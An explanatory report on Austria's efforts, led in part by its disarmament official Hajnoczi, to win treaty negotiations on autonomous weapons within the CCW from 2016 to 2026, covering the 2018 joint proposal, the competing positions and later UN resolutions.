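Austria joined the call for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018. When the review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, 19 states had already called for a ban, and the Holy See was the only European state among them. Every European member supported creating the group, whose mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" committed nobody to a treaty.

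The CCW had planned two sessions on autonomous weapons for 2017 but cancelled the August one for lack of money, so the talks didn't start until November, when the group met for a single week. Hajnoczi was probably still ambassador then.

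## What did he and Austria propose in 2018, and what came of it?

Austria publicly backed a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2018. In August it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) start negotiating a treaty. In November the members agreed only to continue discussions. Hajnoczi, who by then ran the disarmament department in Vienna, spoke publicly on the subject at least three times before he retired in 2020.

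### Austria backs a ban

The Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. On the last day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) announced that it had added Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti to its list of countries calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, bringing the total from 22 to 26. Austria was the first member of the European Union to support a ban. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) calls it the first European state to do so, but the Holy See had done so earlier.

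Austria also wanted the CCW's members to adopt a negotiating mandate that November. According to Wareham, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. About two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need for it yet, so Austria disagreed with most of its EU partners.

The 26 countries did not all want the same thing. China told the campaign that it would ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. It also defined them very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once activated and able to evolve. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up very little.

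Hajnoczi was probably director by April. If so, his department prepared the delegation's instructions. No source shows whether the change of policy began with him, his staff or the minister.

### The proposal with Brazil and Chile

Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted their joint paper for the experts' second session, held from 27 to 31 August. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, but in the experts' own report it is CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14. The three governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ensure human control over the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons. Those functions are selecting and attacking targets, and do not include steering or navigation.

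Human Rights Watch (2018), which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, supported the proposal and said the negotiations would begin in 2019. It asked for at least four weeks of meetings that year, so that states could finish within twelve months.

Austria had called for a ban in April, but the August proposal was for a duty to keep human control. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018), Brazil described the proposal on 10 October 2018 as a "positive obligation" on human control, and on 29 October as an obligation to outlaw any weapon without it. Human Rights Watch considered the two obligations effectively the same.

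That is true of a weapon that nobody could ever control. But many weapons can operate with or without supervision, and a duty to keep control would restrict how armies use those weapons without forbidding armies to own them. The duty also had a practical advantage, because negotiators must agree on what belongs to a class of weapons before they can ban it, and four years of meetings had not produced a definition.

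They would still have had to agree on what counts as control. The United Nations report on the 2018 sessions shows the difficulty with the example of an anti-tank artillery shell. The gun crew chooses an area, and the shell releases two munitions. Each scans a patch of ground 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, then either fires a metal slug at a vehicle it detects or destroys itself. Nobody can call the munitions back. The shell had been in service for fifteen years, and two countries had approved it in legal reviews.

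The crew decides where and when to fire, and the sensors determine which vehicle to hit. The treaty would have outlawed this weapon, which European armies already owned, if human control means choosing the target. But if choosing the area is enough, the treaty would have allowed much of what campaigners wanted to stop.

Austria had tried a similar approach in October 2006, when it and five other states submitted a proposal on cluster munitions with almost the same title as the 2018 one. The CCW's members did not agree to negotiate a ban, and by 2008 its supporters had concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW. Diplomats who remembered this, or the landmine treaty before it, would have known that a refusal in 2018 might not end the matter.

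### What Hajnoczi said

On 17 October 2018 Hajnoczi and Wareham co-chaired a discussion in New York, alongside the meetings of the General Assembly's First Committee. Austria's UN mission and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots organised it. UNODA's account of the event gives the day but not the year. The year comes from the campaign, which describes the same event, with speakers from the same three organisations, among its 2018 activities.

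Hajnoczi opened by saying that machines able to kill people on their own were a matter for ethics and human rights as well as disarmament. "Once they are introduced onto the battlefield, it might be too late," he said. The three speakers all had doubts about the weapons. Lucy Suchman of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted people to deliberate about the target before every attack. Branka Marijan of the Canadian group Project Ploughshares accepted that autonomous weapons might be more precise, but thought this would make governments more willing to go to war. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association feared the weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence. Diplomats from Brazil, Ecuador, France, New Zealand and Portugal were in the audience.

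Two days later The New York Times quoted Hajnoczi as saying a machine "doesn't have any measure of moral judgment or mercy". This moral objection would still apply to a machine that never hit a civilian by mistake.

His fullest known statement on autonomous weapons is a speech he gave on 20 February 2020 at Brazil's naval war college. It was printed in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a foundation linked to the Brazilian foreign ministry. His argument there was mainly legal. He said the laws of war address states and people, so nobody can hand a legal duty over to a machine. He added that a judgement that an attack is proportionate has to remain valid until the weapon strikes, so a commander cannot make it well in advance in a town, where the situation changes quickly.

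He then discussed the reviews that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to conduct before adopting a new weapon. Governments usually keep the results secret. Each interprets the law in its own way, so one country may approve a weapon that another would reject. He said that states had written clearer rules when they needed them in the past, as they did for blinding lasers. He concluded that they needed a new protocol to set the minimum level of human control.

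This was his best argument, because it does not depend on what machines will be able to do. Austria held that existing law already required human control, but the argument still gave it a reason to want a treaty, because governments read that law differently.

He was less careful about which weapons he meant. At one point he gave "weapon systems with autonomy in critical functions" as an example of weapons that are unlawful by design. Taken literally, that includes the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. He most likely meant only systems without meaningful human control, since his conclusion covered only those and he agreed with the Red Cross that limits on a system's task, area and operating time make it more predictable.

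He added that the logical course for "all who prefer to keep the issue in the CCW" was to agree to negotiate there. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who spoke on the same panel, said more bluntly that some states had used the consensus rule to block progress and that it was time to consider another forum. Hajnoczi is not known to have made another public statement on autonomous weapons before he retired that October.

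### A treaty, a declaration or more talks

Austria's proposal competed with two others. France and Germany wanted a political declaration, and the United States and Russia wanted to continue the discussions without committing to any outcome.

Supporters of a treaty thought time was short, because governments give up a weapon more easily before their armies have it, as they did with blinding lasers. *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018), written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that opponents of a treaty were in effect asking to wait until armies had deployed the weapons. Acheson also pointed out that states had dealt with biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster bombs through binding treaties, which stigmatise a weapon more than a declaration does.

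A declaration would have been quicker. France and Germany argued that it would send a strong signal about human control and accountability while the experts worked on the harder questions, and that both camps might accept it. About ten other countries, most of them European, liked the idea. Germany's foreign minister urged the General Assembly in September to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons", but German officials then explained that they were not pursuing a ban at that time.

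Acheson correctly doubted that a declaration would be easier to get, since the United States and Russia could block that too. France and Germany could have gathered signatures outside the CCW, as the supporters of a declaration on protecting schools in wartime had done with some 80 governments. But the main military powers would probably not have signed, and a weaker text was attractive mainly because it might win them over.

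Those who wanted more discussion pointed first to the lack of an agreed definition. Finland told the First Committee in October that states should not ban these weapons before agreeing on their characteristics. Karl Chang, a lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told the Rio seminar that people are bad at predicting technology, since they expected flying cars and largely failed to foresee the internet. If he was right, a treaty written too early could ban the wrong things, including weapons that would spare civilians. Delegates at the 2018 talks heard about one possible example, an underwater vessel then in development. It would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if the ship was civilian.

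Opponents of new law also said that existing law was enough. It applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. Chang wanted the experts to spell out what that law requires of weapons with autonomous functions and to collect good practice on legal reviews, risk reduction and how operators work with machines. Armies could have used such guidance without waiting years for a treaty to come into force.

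The claim about sparing civilians was hard to judge in 2018. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist of Tata Consultancy Services, warned the experts that otherwise accurate deep learning systems sometimes make glaring errors with great confidence. A weapon could therefore do better than soldiers on average and still attack something no soldier would mistake for a target.

Ayman Sorour, of the non-governmental organisation Protection, objected that some governments that called existing law sufficient had violated it in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. That is a reason to distrust those governments, but it is a weak argument for the treaty, because they could violate that too. Hajnoczi's point about diverging legal reviews is a better answer to Chang. Shared guidance might narrow the differences between reviews, but no government would have to follow it.

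### How the CCW settled on more talks

A treaty had more support than either alternative, though it is hard to say how much more. Acheson wrote that "the vast majority of countries" wanted one, including the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, which had issued joint statements for their members. In May 2018 Wareham counted at least 32 countries that had said they wanted new law. By November the campaign's list of supporters of a ban had reached 28, but Boulanin and colleagues note that three of them, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, did not belong to the CCW, which then had 125 members.

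Under the consensus rule, the exact number made no difference. Surber (2018) reported in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* that the August session ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning. The experts accepted neither the treaty nor the declaration and recommended another ten days of talks in 2019 under their existing mandate.

They did agree on ten "possible guiding principles". One was that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Another was that states should consider how the new technology might help armies comply with the law. The second looks like a concession to Russia, the United States and Israel. According to The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, those countries had wanted the report to mention the technology's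 benefits.

The CCW's members took the final decision at their annual meeting of 21 to 23 November 2018. They renewed the mandate and, because Russia insisted, cut the ten days to seven.

Austria and its allies could have blocked the renewal too, since the rule gave them the same veto as Russia. But that would have ended the expert talks and hurt the countries that wanted a treaty far more than those that did not. More discussion was therefore the only option that no country had a reason to veto, although few preferred it.

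In October Liechtenstein had told the First Committee that the resistance of "very few States" should not stop the majority from setting new standards. But Austria was not yet ready to take the issue outside the CCW. In Rio, fifteen months after the November meeting, Hajnoczi was still asking for a CCW protocol. By then CCW members had endorsed the guiding principles, which now numbered eleven, and he said the experts had to move beyond non-binding principles.

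### After his retirement

Austria took the subject of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly after Kmentt had returned as director. The Assembly can act by majority vote, although its resolutions do not bind states. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, recalled that 70 states supported a joint statement in 2022, and that Austria and ten other countries introduced the first resolution on these weapons a year later. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

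In April 2024 Austria held an international conference in Vienna, where panellists discussed whether states should prohibit autonomous weapons or regulate them, and the consequences of doing nothing (Reaching Critical Will's *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons* has a full account). A second resolution that December set up informal consultations in New York.

Opinion within the CCW had also moved since 2018. In November 2025, more than 40 countries, including Austria, France, Germany and Finland, declared in a working paper that they were ready to negotiate there (United Nations, 2025).

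At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, which still worked by consensus, Austria and six other states sought negotiations, but the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. This goes further than the 2018 decision because it sets a date and at least envisages an agreement, but any one member can still block the result.
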